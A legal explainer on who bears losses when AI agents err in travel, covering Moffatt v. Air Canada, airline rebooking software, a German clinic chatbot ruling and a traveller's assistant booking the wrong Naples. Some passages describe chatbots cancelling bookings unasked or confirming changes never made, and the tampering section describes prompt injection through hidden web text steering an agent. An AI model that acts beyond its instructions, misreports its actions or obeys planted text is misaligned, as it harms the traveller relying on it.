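AURA, American's predictive rebooking tool, sometimes gives away the seat of a passenger who then reaches the gate in time. Under Part 250, that passenger could be owed up to $2,150 if this counts as denied boarding from an oversold flight.

The passenger has a good argument from the purpose of the rule. When an airline overbooks, it bets that some customers won't turn up, and Part 250 makes it pay when it is wrong. With AURA, the airline makes the same bet about one named person. She had a confirmed seat and arrived on time, but the airline gave her seat to somebody else without asking her.

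The airline's best argument is the wording of Part 250, which covers passengers with confirmed reservations on an oversold flight. By the time the rebooked passenger reaches the gate, her confirmed reservation is on the later flight, and the original flight may have exactly as many passengers as seats. The airline can also point to its published plan, which tells customers that it will rebook them when a delay could cause a missed connection. If it had to pay each time it wrongly predicted a missed connection, it might wait until passengers had missed their flights before rebooking them, which would strand more of them overnight.

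The wording probably favours the airline in the US, and the Department of Transportation doesn't appear to have ruled on the question. American took a similar position when it refused to compensate the Traverse City passenger. In *Since when does an airline change your itinerary without asking?*, Elliott concluded that American owed nothing in the two cases from August 2026. He advises anyone who loses a seat at the gate to ask whether it was an involuntary denied boarding and to get the answer in writing. The Traverse City passenger could probably have asked for a refund because the new route arrived almost seven hours late, though a refund is little help to someone already in Chicago.

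European law is much clearer, because the Court of Justice decided almost the same case in 2012. Iberia's flight from A Coruña to Madrid was late, and the airline expected two passengers to miss their connection to Santo Domingo, so it cancelled their boarding passes. They reached the gate during the last call, but Iberia had given their seats to others, and they arrived in Santo Domingo 27 hours late. The court ruled that this was denied boarding, because Iberia had caused the first delay and had wrongly expected them to miss the connection.

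The revised EU261 also covers passengers whom the airline tells in advance that they can't board, even if they never go to the gate. A text message sent while the first plane is still in the air might count as denied boarding, although an airline would argue that it was only helping with a likely missed connection. The distinction matters because airlines can avoid paying for delays and missed connections by proving extraordinary circumstances, but they have no such defence for denied boarding under the revised text.

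These rules can apply to flights inside the United States. In 2022 the Court of Justice applied EU261 to a United Airlines trip from Brussels to San José, California, that was delayed on the flight from Newark. If American's software took Ruth's seat from Boston to Denver on her way home from Lisbon, and she reached the gate in time, she would have a strong claim to €600. She would have to rely on Part 250 if it took her seat from Boston to Lisbon on the way out.

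### Rights, payers and deadlines

These are the rules in force in December 2026, with the changes already adopted for October 2027.

| Event | Right | Who pays | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: airline cancels or significantly changes a flight, and the passenger declines to travel | Refund of the unused fare, taxes and extras | Merchant of record | 7 business days for credit cards, 20 calendar days otherwise. For an agency and a credit card, the 7 days start when the airline sends it the refund information |
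| US: bumped from an oversold flight | 200% or 400% of the one-way fare, up to $1,075 or $2,150 | Airline | Normally the same day |
| US: second thoughts after booking at least a week ahead | Free 24-hour hold or free cancellation, as the airline chooses | Airline, for tickets it sold itself | 24 hours from booking |
| US: passenger wants a person | Free access to a live agent | Airline | At any hour, with no fixed limit on the wait |
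| International trip: losses caused by delay | Proven losses, up to a limit | Airline | 2 years to sue |
| EU and UK: airline cancels | Refund or another flight, with meals and a hotel while waiting | Operating airline | Refund within 7 days |
| EU and UK: more than 3 hours late, or cancelled at short notice | €250 to €600, or £220 to £520 | Operating airline, unless extraordinary circumstances apply | In the EU from October 2027, claim within 9 months and get payment or reasons within 30 days |
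| EU and UK: denied boarding | The same payment, plus a refund or another flight | Operating airline | At once. In the EU from October 2027, within 7 days |
| EU and UK: package holiday goes wrong | Repair, a lower price or, after a serious failure, a refund | Organiser | 14 days for a refund after cancellation |

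## When an airline's or seller's own agent makes the mistake

An airline owes those refunds and payments even if nobody made a mistake. If the airline's own chatbot gives Ruth a wrong answer or cancels her ticket, she may also have a claim for the loss the mistake caused. The case people usually cite for this is about a bereavement discount.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to an Air Canada page with the opposite rule, which was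 that customers could not claim the rate after travelling.

Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and one home for C$845.38, then applied for the discount, which Air Canada refused. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. A representative admitted that the chat contained "misleading words" but pointed to the link. Moffatt turned down a C$200 coupon and took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles claims of up to C$5,000.

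In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Some retellings, including Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026), attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but it was Rivers's summary of the airline's argument. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for all of it.

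Air Canada also said that Moffatt could have found the right rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to know which part of the site to trust. The airline's last argument, which relied on its tariff (its published terms), also failed because it never gave the tribunal a copy.

Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had carelessly given false information and Moffatt had lost money by relying on it. He awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare including taxes. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02, which the airline had 14 days to pay. Rivers seems to have made two C$10 arithmetic errors, since his own figures give a difference of C$670.88.

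The ruling binds only the two parties. Other courts and other members of the same tribunal can ignore it. In an email exchange among academic lawyers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Low, 2024), Steve Hedley called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

In October 2025 a higher court cast doubt on the tribunal's power over airlines by ruling that claims over delays, cancellations and denied boarding belonged with Canada's transport regulator. The province's Court of Appeal reversed this ruling on 26 August 2026, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *BC Court of Appeal Decision on the CRT's Jurisdiction Over Flight-related Disputes* (2026). *CRT can hear passenger compensation claims against airlines* (Singh, 2026) reports that passengers may also assign such claims to third parties.

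### Four routes to a claim

Suppose Ruth buys her $840 ticket directly from the airline after its chatbot tells her she can cancel at any time for a $50 fee. The fare is actually non-refundable, so when she cancels, the airline keeps the $840. She has four possible legal routes, though not every country offers all of them.

| Route | What Ruth must show | What she can get |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation | The airline owed her a duty of care and carelessly gave her a wrong answer. She reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result | Enough to put her where she would have been without the wrong answer |
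| Contract on the chatbot's terms | The answer was a definite promise, she had it before she paid, and no other term overrides it | What the promise was worth, here $790 |
| Apparent authority | The airline's own conduct made it reasonable to believe that the chatbot could agree to this | The same $790, as if a clerk with authority had agreed |
| Ban on unfair or misleading practices | The answer was likely to mislead an ordinary customer and affect her decision | Usually an order or fine against the company, sometimes compensation |

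The first two routes can give very different results. If Ruth would have bought the same cheap ticket anyway, the wrong answer cost her nothing and she has no claim for misrepresentation, but she could still claim $790 under a contract. Moffatt avoided this problem by saying they would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare, and Rivers believed them because they had researched the discount and pursued it persistently.

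A contract claim depends on which terms are binding. Airlines' conditions commonly state that no employee or agent can change them. Low asked whether Air Canada's tariff had such a clause, and whether it would be enforceable against a consumer in Canada. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 makes a contract claim easier, because what a trader tells a consumer about a service becomes a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to buy.

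Under the rule of apparent authority for human agents, a company that puts someone behind its ticket desk can't escape a deal by later revealing that he had no power to make it. Morgan Lewis' *AI Concierge Services* raises the same issue for a booking bot, asking whether the company gave it authority to complete the transaction and whether the interface made it look as if it had. A line in the terms of use calling the bot "merely a tool" is relevant, but so are the design of the service and what the company told the customer. If the airline advertises that its chatbot can change flights, Ruth can reasonably believe it when it confirms a change. It would be harder for her to reasonably believe an implausible promise, such as free business class for life.

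Lawyers disagree about whether this rule covers software. Schneier on Security argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarizes a July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts. It explains that English law doesn't regard AI as a legal person, so a company can't be vicariously liable for it as it can for an employee. But the taskforce thought that a company would generally be liable for negligent misrepresentation if it presented the chatbot as speaking for it. On that view the chatbot's words are the company's own. This may suit Ruth better, because a company can argue that a clerk exceeded his authority but can't argue that about a tool, which has no authority. The statement doesn't bind courts, and it doesn't cover how AI forms contracts.

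### Why Moffatt might have lost in the United States

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stops US states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), customers sued over changes to a frequent-flyer programme. The Supreme Court blocked their claim under Illinois's consumer fraud law but allowed their contract claim, even though both rested on the same facts, as 43(B)log's *federal preemption for airlines doesn’t extend to Delta’s “carbon neutral” ads* (2024) explains. In *Ginsberg v. Northwest*, a trial court dismissed claims of negligent and intentional misrepresentation because of the Act, according to the appeal ruling on FindLaw.

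Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation about a fare, so a US court would probably have dismissed it. Ruth should argue instead that the chatbot's answer was part of her contract. She would then have to overcome any clause saying that agents can't change the terms. The Act is about airlines, so a hotel whose chatbot misquotes a cancellation fee can't use it as a defense. An online agency might be able to if the dispute is over an air fare.

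Federal law also bans unfair and deceptive practices by airlines and ticket agents, but the Department of Transportation enforces it and passengers can't sue under it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices most other businesses, has no power over airlines. Its 2024 statement that there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books" therefore matters more for hotels and booking sites.

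### Later rulings and regulators

The most useful later court decision concerns a German beauty clinic. In April 2025 its chatbot said the two doctors who ran the clinic, known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They were not, and two other specialist titles the chatbot gave them don't exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued, and in May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic not to repeat the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

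The clinic said that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody had decided on those answers. The court found that the clinic had enough control, because the false answers stopped after the clinic responded to the complaint by adding an instruction and a filter for the word "Facharzt" (specialist). According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final as of June because the court had allowed an appeal. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) presents the ruling and *Moffatt* together as a sign that judges will treat chatbots like ordinary web pages. Two weeks after the Hamm ruling, another German court, LG München I (2026), held that Google's AI search summaries are Google's own content.

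*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), states that a business is responsible for an AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent. The CMA expects staff to review the agent's refund decisions regularly and to correct faults quickly. A company that breaks consumer law can face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The law is binding, though the guidance itself is not, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes.

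Dutch regulators also hold businesses fully responsible for what their chatbots tell customers, according to bz.nl's *AP and ACM concerned about AI chatbots*. The consumer authority ACM (2026) planned to finish guidelines on customer-service chatbots this autumn.

### Testing the company's defences

**The right answer was on another page.** This defence failed in both cases, even though Air Canada's chatbot had linked to the correct page in the same reply. It has a better chance if the correction was displayed prominently to Ruth before she paid. If the payment screen showed "non-refundable" beside the price, she would struggle to show that she reasonably relied on the chat. The UK Act similarly lets a trader qualify a statement if it does so on the same occasion. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that English courts can also reduce damages when the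 claimant contributed to the loss.

A seller may argue that it warned customers that AI makes mistakes. The German clinic argued that customers know this and check the chatbot's answers. The court found no evidence that they do, and added that the clinic was unlikely to have installed a chatbot that its customers distrusted. Morgan Lewis makes a related point about services that companies market as hands-free while their terms tell the customer to verify every detail. A specific warning should work better than a general one. If the chatbot had told Ruth that it couldn't confirm refund rules and had sent her to the fare conditions, she would have had no promise to rely on.

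A buyer generally can't hold a seller to a price he knows is a mistake. In December 2023 a user persuaded a California car dealer's chatbot to "agree" to sell him a large SUV for $1. The dealer didn't honour the deal, and a court would be unlikely to make it do so. Air Canada could not have used this defence. Plenty of companies pay refunds on a form sent in afterwards, so a grieving customer had no reason to doubt the chatbot when it said Air Canada did too.

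The Hamm court left open whether a company is liable for a false answer that the user provoked with leading questions. Since 2015, the US Department of Transportation has let airlines cancel tickets sold at mistaken fares if they refund the ticket and cover reasonable costs the passenger incurred by relying on it, such as a non-refundable hotel room.

**Blaming the software vendor** is a weak defence against the customer. The clinic said that an outside firm had built its chatbot using only accurate text, and the court held the clinic responsible for its contractor's work. The company can pursue the vendor afterwards. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) discusses such a claim for a contribution under English law. How much the company recovers will depend on its contract with the vendor, which doesn't affect Ruth's claim.

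**We were careful.** Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers had no tests or error rates to weigh. A better-prepared airline might show that it had tested hundreds of refund questions and fixed each wrong answer within a day. Under English law, the carelessness would have to be in how the company designed, tested and deployed the system, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*. Showing care is probably the best defence to a negligence claim. It doesn't help against a contract claim, and the Hamm court didn't require fault before ordering the clinic to stop.

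Since 1 January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to Baker Botts. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability. The law doesn't create a new claim, so it won't help a passenger if federal airline law blocks their claim.

### When the agent acts without being asked

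A wrong action by the airline's chatbot harms Ruth directly, whereas a wrong answer harms her only if she acts on it. The law is also simpler for wrong actions. If she asks what it would cost to cancel and the chatbot cancels her booking, the airline still owes her the flight. Unless she told it to cancel, the airline has broken its contract, and she doesn't have to prove that it was careless or that she relied on anything. The dispute will be about whether what she typed was an instruction to cancel.

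If the same flights now cost $1,200, an $840 refund from the airline leaves her $360 short. The airline should instead restore her original seats at no charge or, if they are gone, move her to the closest flights in the same cabin at no extra charge. If it has none, it should pay for a seat on another airline. Morgan Lewis lists other costs that a fair remedy may have to include, such as replacement lodging and ground transport. If an online agency's chatbot cancelled the ticket, the agency should buy the seat back and pay any fare increase.

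None of these laws sets a deadline for undoing a chatbot's mistake. The US refund rules don't apply because the flight still operates, and the bumping rules apply only if the flight is oversold. European law protects passengers better. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that the airline LATAM owed a passenger compensation after telling her in advance that it wouldn't carry her, even though she never went to the gate. If the airline's chatbot cancelled Ruth's booking home from Lisbon and staff refused to restore it, she could use that ruling to claim €600 as well as another flight.

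A sensible standard would be for the company to restore the booking on first contact if the flight leaves within three days, and on the same day otherwise, and to settle any dispute over the transcript later. Restoring an empty seat costs the airline little, but if it waits, it may have to buy one from a competitor. Ruth should contact the airline as soon as she notices the mistake, partly because courts expect people to limit their losses. In the EU, a chatbot can't be the only way to reach a seller, but customers have no general right to a human, according to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series Topic 2*. US airlines must offer a live agent. A tribunal is too slow to save a trip. Moffatt waited 15 months from the first refund request to the award.

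Sometimes a chatbot confirms a change that it never made. Suppose it tells Ruth that it has moved her from a Wednesday flight to a Thursday one. She stays an extra night in Lisbon, then finds at the airport that her ticket was still for Wednesday and the airline has recorded her as a no-show. She relied on a false statement, and she can also argue that the airline agreed to the change and failed to carry it out. Staff should treat her as a passenger with a Thursday booking. The airline can prevent the error by letting the chatbot confirm a change only after ordinary program code has checked that the new flight is on the ticket.

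## When the traveller's own agent makes the mistake

If Ruth's own assistant makes the mistake, the airline or hotel may have done nothing wrong. Suppose a year after Lisbon she is flying to Rome and asks the assistant for a quiet hotel by the sea in Naples. It books two non-refundable nights for $620, and the confirmation gives an address in Naples, Florida. Morgan Lewis uses the same mix-up as its example of an AI booking error.

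The mistake costs her more than the $620 she paid for the Florida room. The room she wanted in Italy was $700 when the assistant made the booking, and it is $900 by the time she notices. She pays $1,520 for a weekend that should have cost $700, a loss of $820. Even with a full refund for the Florida room, she would still lose $200.

### Why the booking counts as Ruth's

The hotel can keep the $620 only if Ruth has a contract with it. In the United States she very probably does, even though she never saw its website and never meant to go to Florida. Courts are likely to treat her assistant's order as her own, which lawyers call attribution.

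The main source is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. A program and a person can also form one if the person does something she knows will complete the deal, such as clicking "buy". Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

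Section 14 establishes that a contract can exist, and section 9 deals with whose contract it is. An order is Ruth's if it was her act, and the hotel can prove that in any manner, including by showing that a security check worked, as Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* explains. The law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* quotes the drafters' notes to the Act. In their view, a machine's actions bind its user, and the necessary intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine". The federal E-SIGN Act on electronic signatures also depends on attribution.

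This rule has a practical reason. The hotel sees a name, a card and an order for two nights, but not what Ruth typed. If her private instructions could undo the booking later, hotels would have to treat every order from an agent as provisional, and many would refuse such orders.

Ruth would have a better defence if a person had made the booking. If she had asked a friend to book a room in Italy and he booked one in Florida, a court would ask whether she had authorised it or led the hotel to think she had. If she had done neither, she would owe nothing and the hotel could pursue the friend. Software can't owe the hotel anything. The idea that a chatbot is only a tool helped Ruth against the airline, which was responsible for its own tool, but it works against her here because the agent is her tool.

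Proskauer questions the drafters' assumption that the people who program a machine want the same thing as the person who uses it. A provider could program its assistant to prefer a hotel chain that pays it commission, and the intention behind the Florida booking would then be partly the provider's. A court might still hold Ruth to her contract with an innocent hotel, but she would have a much stronger complaint against the provider.

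Payment law starts from a similar position. Under the US rules on debit cards and bank transfers, a consumer who gives an agent her credentials is generally responsible for the payments it makes, even those that go beyond her instructions, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). Additional rules apply to disputes over card charges.

### Does the right to undo an error cover one's own agent?

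Section 10 of UETA also lets a person undo the result of an error she made while dealing with another party's software, if the software gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* lists three further conditions. Once she learns of the error, she must promptly tell the other party that she didn't intend to be bound. She must also take reasonable steps to return whatever she received, and she must not have benefited from it. The parties can't waive this right by contract.

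Suppose Ruth used the hotel's own website, typed 11 rooms instead of 1, and the site charged her card without showing a summary. She could undo the order by writing to the hotel that day.

Some lawyers think the right goes much further. In *From Chatbot to Checkout*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, reads it as letting people get out of purchases made by their own shopping agents if they had no chance to catch the error. Stern and Greenwood agree in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, and add that a provider's disclaimer can't remove the right. If they are correct, Ruth can cancel the Florida room, because her assistant never showed her the address.

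The wording of Section 10 makes that difficult. It covers only errors that the individual herself makes, and only when she is dealing with "the electronic agent of another person". If the assistant misread a clear request, Ruth made no error, and the assistant is supposed to be her own electronic agent. A lawyer could try to get around this in two ways.

The lawyer could argue that the assistant belongs to the provider, so Ruth was dealing with another person's software when she gave it an unclear instruction. That would make the provider the other party, and Ruth could undo only the instruction the provider received. The hotel wouldn't be affected, because it received a clear order for a room in Florida.

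A better argument is that if the assistant's acts are Ruth's, its errors are hers too, and it made this one while dealing with the hotel's booking system. The argument fails if the hotel's site displayed a summary with the full address before the final click, even though only software read it. It is strongest when the assistant orders through a direct connection with no review step. The drafters' official comment to section 10 also weighs against the argument. It limits the right to errors that people make and leaves an electronic agent's errors to the rest of the section and the general law of mistake.

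So the right probably doesn't reach the assistant's misreading in most states. Three states have slightly different wording, which could matter:

- In Nevada, the error need only be "made in dealing with" the other party's software, according to Public.Law's *NRS 719.270*. The statute doesn't specify who has to make it, so an assistant's error on the hotel's site could count.
- Vermont's version covers an error "on the part of the individual" as well as one she made herself, in the text on Justia's *2019 Vermont Statutes* (2019). That might include an error by something acting for her.
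- Maine refers to the electronic agent "of a person", not "of another person", in Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes*. Ruth's own assistant could qualify, though she would still have to explain why the hotel should lose its booking.

A court might treat these differences as accidents of drafting, since the Act is meant to work the same way everywhere.

Another rule in Section 10 could be more useful in future. If two parties agree on a security procedure and one of them skips it, the other can undo any error that the procedure would have caught. Consumer Reports gives the example of a consumer and a retailer agreeing on a spending limit for her agent. A hotel could similarly agree to check each order against the traveller's signed mandate. If Ruth's mandate was for Italy and the hotel didn't check it, she could cancel.

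If neither rule applies, she has to rely on the law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood illustrate it with a customer whose agent books Paris, France, instead of Paris, Texas. A person can escape a contract because of her own mistake if it concerned a basic assumption, made a material difference to her, and wasn't a risk she had taken on. She must also show that the other party had reason to know of the mistake, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Ruth easily meets the first two tests. But a Florida hotel has no reason to suspect a mistake when a guest from Denver books a room, unless the assistant's notes mentioned, for example, that she would arrive by train from Rome airport.

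### Five ways to end up in Florida

The hotel's claim is much the same whatever caused the error, unless the seller was at fault. But who should reimburse Ruth depends heavily on the cause.

| Cause | What happened | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Vague instruction | Ruth wrote "Naples", and the assistant had no other clue | Ruth |
| Misreading | The assistant had her flight to Rome and still chose Florida | Ruth at first, then the provider if its terms or consumer law allow |
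| Wrong data | A booking site listed the Florida hotel under Naples, Italy | The booking site or the hotel |
| Supplier's change | The Italian hotel cancelled, and the assistant accepted another room "in Naples" | The supplier, unless the acceptance released it |
| Tampering | Hidden text on a web page steered the assistant to Florida | The culprit in theory, Ruth or the provider in practice |

Ruth bears the cost of a truly vague instruction because only she knew which Naples she meant. But these assistants usually have more to go on than the instruction itself. If the assistant had booked her flight to Rome, or could read her mailbox, it had the information to tell which one she meant. A travel clerk who knew about that flight and booked Naples, Florida, without asking would have been careless. To tell whether the instruction was vague or the assistant misread it, somebody has to check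 the logs of what information the assistant had, and the provider holds them.

When the assistant misreads Ruth's instructions, the provider's software has caused the whole loss, but she still has to recover the money from the provider. Her contract claim depends on terms the provider wrote, and American courts commonly refuse negligence claims between parties to a contract when the loss is purely financial. She would do better if the provider counted as her legal agent, as a human travel agency can, because it would then have a duty to follow her instructions. Stern and Greenwood advise providers to think carefully before taking on that role.

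Her approval can also move the loss back to her. If she tapped "confirm" under an address in Naples, Florida, the provider and the hotel can both argue that she adopted the booking. But if the screen read only "Naples, 2 nights, $620", she did not approve the Florida location. Morgan Lewis expects providers to resist claims from travellers who approved an accurate confirmation without reading it, which seems fair only if the confirmation was short enough to read.

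The traveller's case is easiest when the seller supplied the wrong data. A booking site that lists a Florida hotel under Italy has misdescribed what it sells, and she can bring the same claims as a customer misled by a seller's chatbot, as in *Moffatt*. The site may object that it misled only a piece of software, but if the assistant's order is attributed to her, so is its reliance on the listing. The assistant's provider may share the blame if the assistant ignored a Florida postcode in the listing.

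In the fourth case, the assistant booked the right hotel, but the hotel overbooked and cancelled. The booking site's software then offered a "comparable room in Naples", which the assistant accepted within seconds. The supplier broke its contract and owes Ruth a refund, and often the extra cost of a similar room, but it will say that she agreed to a replacement. She may lose the refund, as she could by accepting an airline's alternative flight. In both cases, her mandate should define which substitutes the assistant may accept.

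Tampering is usually done by prompt injection, which means planting text that an AI system will treat as an instruction. If the Florida hotel planted it, Ruth can cancel the contract for fraud. If a third party did it to earn a commission on the sale, the hotel may be innocent, and if so it can still insist on payment. The culprit will be hard to find. Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* describes similar attacks that add items to a shopper's cart or send gift cards to the attacker. The provider can test for hidden text that the traveller can't see, so it has its weakest excuse in this case for leaving her with the loss.

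### What the providers' terms offer

In consumer terms from 2024 and 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all warned users that the service could be wrong and capped their own liability. OpenAI's cap for US users was the greater of $100 and what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Google's was the greater of $200 and 12 months' fees. Anthropic's was the greater of $100 and six months' payments.

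| Company | Most it would pay a free user | Most it would pay a user on $20 a month |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $100 | $240 |
| Google | $200 | $240 |
| Anthropic | $100 | $120 |

Ruth lost $820. These amounts are not guaranteed, since she would first have to show that the company was liable. The terms also excluded indirect losses, which might include the more expensive room in Italy. None of the three promised to reimburse a wrong booking, and Anthropic's terms warned that the system's actions may not work as the user intended.

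Proskauer found that the makers of early AI devices went further, using their terms to ask users to cover the company against claims arising from the devices' use. The firm expects courts to look to terms of service first, but a court may refuse to enforce a clause that the user had no fair chance to see, or one so one-sided that it is unconscionable. The promises in a company's advertising matter as well. In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned companies against using agents to shield themselves from blame, according to *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) by Chargeflow, which sells payment-dispute software.

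Sellers are also writing terms that cover AI agents. The US retailer Target now treats purchases by a customer's agent as "authorized by you", according to The Machine Herald's *Target Rewrites Its Terms So Customers Eat the Cost* (2026). This is weak evidence because AI writes the site's articles, but such a clause would mostly restate existing attribution rules. United's contract is harsher because it lets the airline cancel a booking that an agent made.

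A small travel company may find it hard to afford generous refunds. It often builds its assistant on another company's AI model. Stern and Greenwood found that many model companies' contracts put much of the liability on the business using the model, sometimes without a cap. If the travel company reimbursed Ruth, it probably couldn't recover the money from the maker of the model that misread her.

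### The position in Europe and Britain

*Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) concludes that existing EU rules give little guidance on how to divide the loss from an agent's wrong purchase between consumer, provider and trader. Under EU law, a consumer isn't bound by an order unless the trader gets her explicit acknowledgement that she must pay, usually through the wording of the order button. Busch, a German law professor, considers it unresolved whether an agent can give that acknowledgement for her, so a European traveller in Ruth's position could argue that she owes the hotel nothing. The EU's 14-day right to withdraw from online purchases wouldn't help her, because it excludes hotel rooms booked for particular dates.

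Busch also helped write the most detailed proposal for filling the gap, a set of 25 non-binding model rules on digital assistants. The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for legal reform, adopted the rules in April 2025 (European Law Institute, *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). They treat the traveller's contract with the provider separately from her contract with the seller (European Law Institute, *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*).

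Under Article 6, the provider must have the assistant ask for confirmation, give the consumer a chance to object, or let her opt out entirely. If the assistant gives her a chance to object, Ruth might get a message that in an hour it will book a room in Naples, Florida, unless she stops it. Articles 12 and 15 deal with conflicts of interest and warning users about problematic sellers. Article 22 limits when the assistant's actions count as the consumer's. The rules also cover the provider's liability to third parties, so a hotel might have a claim against the provider when a booking falls through.

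UNCITRAL, the UN trade law commission, adopted a comparable limit in its 2024 model law on automated contracting. The other party can't rely on an automated action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. This would protect Ruth if her assistant booked 100 rooms, but probably not if it placed an ordinary order for one room in the wrong Naples. The two bodies are now working on standard contract terms for such assistants, due to be completed in March 2027 according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*.

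The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would set binding rules. According to Chargeflow, Article 26 would have each consumer choose at first use whether her agent must confirm every contract, only some, or none. If confirmation is required, the agent would first have to show her the key information. A provider that earns money for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, would have to disclose this and get her confirmation whatever setting she chose.

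That would prevent some Florida bookings, but it doesn't decide who pays for the rest, because the proposal leaves the validity of the contract to national law. The provider is also in a strong position if she picks "no confirmation". Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Act as a whole leaves too much responsibility with users. Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

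The proposal also leaves a gap on tampering. It would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, but text hidden from people and aimed at software manipulates an agent. Busch points out that current EU law doesn't protect agents the way it protects consumers. A court could reasonably hold that deceiving Ruth's assistant deceives Ruth, though it would be better if the final text settled this.

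Until the law changes, European travellers can rely on general consumer law against the provider. Under the EU's rules on digital services, a customer whose assistant doesn't perform as promised is entitled to a repair, a lower price or an end to the contract. A lower price on a $20 subscription would do little to cover an $820 loss, and the traveller's right to damages depends on national law. But a court applying EU rules on unfair terms can strike out a liability cap that a US court might enforce.

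The UK position is similar. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires traders to perform services with reasonable care and skill, and they can't contract out of that duty. Booking Florida for someone with a ticket to Rome looks like a breach, if the contract is for a booking service and not just access to software. Few cases may have arisen so far. CMS's *AI shopping agents* notes that some agents could complete purchases in the UK in summer 2025, but companies then added guardrails to prevent this. The Treasury consulted until October 2026 on whether payment rules need to change for agents, and had not responded by mid-November.

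### Why the new product liability rules probably won't help

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and, for the first time, expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, and the maker can't limit its liability by contract. An assistant that confuses two cities might well be defective.

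But the directive provides compensation only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss or corruption of data. Ruth's wasted hotel bill is none of these. Under the preamble, "pure economic loss" doesn't trigger liability by itself.

The result changes if somebody is injured. Suppose the assistant sends a traveller who needs dialysis to a town without a clinic and she ends up in hospital. She could claim for the injury and the resulting financial losses, though she would still have to show the defect caused her illness. Under this directive, a provider planning for Europe should therefore worry more about medical needs than about wasted fares.

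### Who should bear the loss?

There is a good argument for leaving the loss with the traveller. Ruth chose to delegate, wrote the request and enjoys the time she saves. If she pays for mistakes, she has a reason to write "Naples, Italy" and to read the confirmation. Outsiders also can't easily tell an agent's error from a traveller's change of mind. A traveller who finds a nicer room the next day could blame her agent, and honest customers would bear the cost. The argument weakens when the instruction was clear, because more careful wording wouldn't have helped and she can't inspect or repair the software.

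The provider can prevent most of these errors cheaply. Ordinary code could compare the hotel's location with the arrival airport and stop any booking on the wrong continent. The provider can also spread the cost of the remaining errors. If one booking in 500 went wrong and each cost $820, reimbursing everyone would add $1.64 to each booking. That is a small fee for protection against an $820 loss that could spoil Ruth's holiday. Paying for errors would also give the provider a reason to make its agent ask when unsure.

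Companies have accepted comparable risks before. Proskauer says that large AI companies began covering their users against some copyright claims in 2023, and suggests that competition could produce other terms that favour users. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* describes a US Senate bill that would also push providers to accept more risk, by making agents operate like fiduciaries, who must put the client's interests first. But a free assistant has no booking fee from which to pay claims, and a small company could fail after a run of errors. Such a company could refuse to make non-refundable bookings without a confirmation, and little would be lost if it did.

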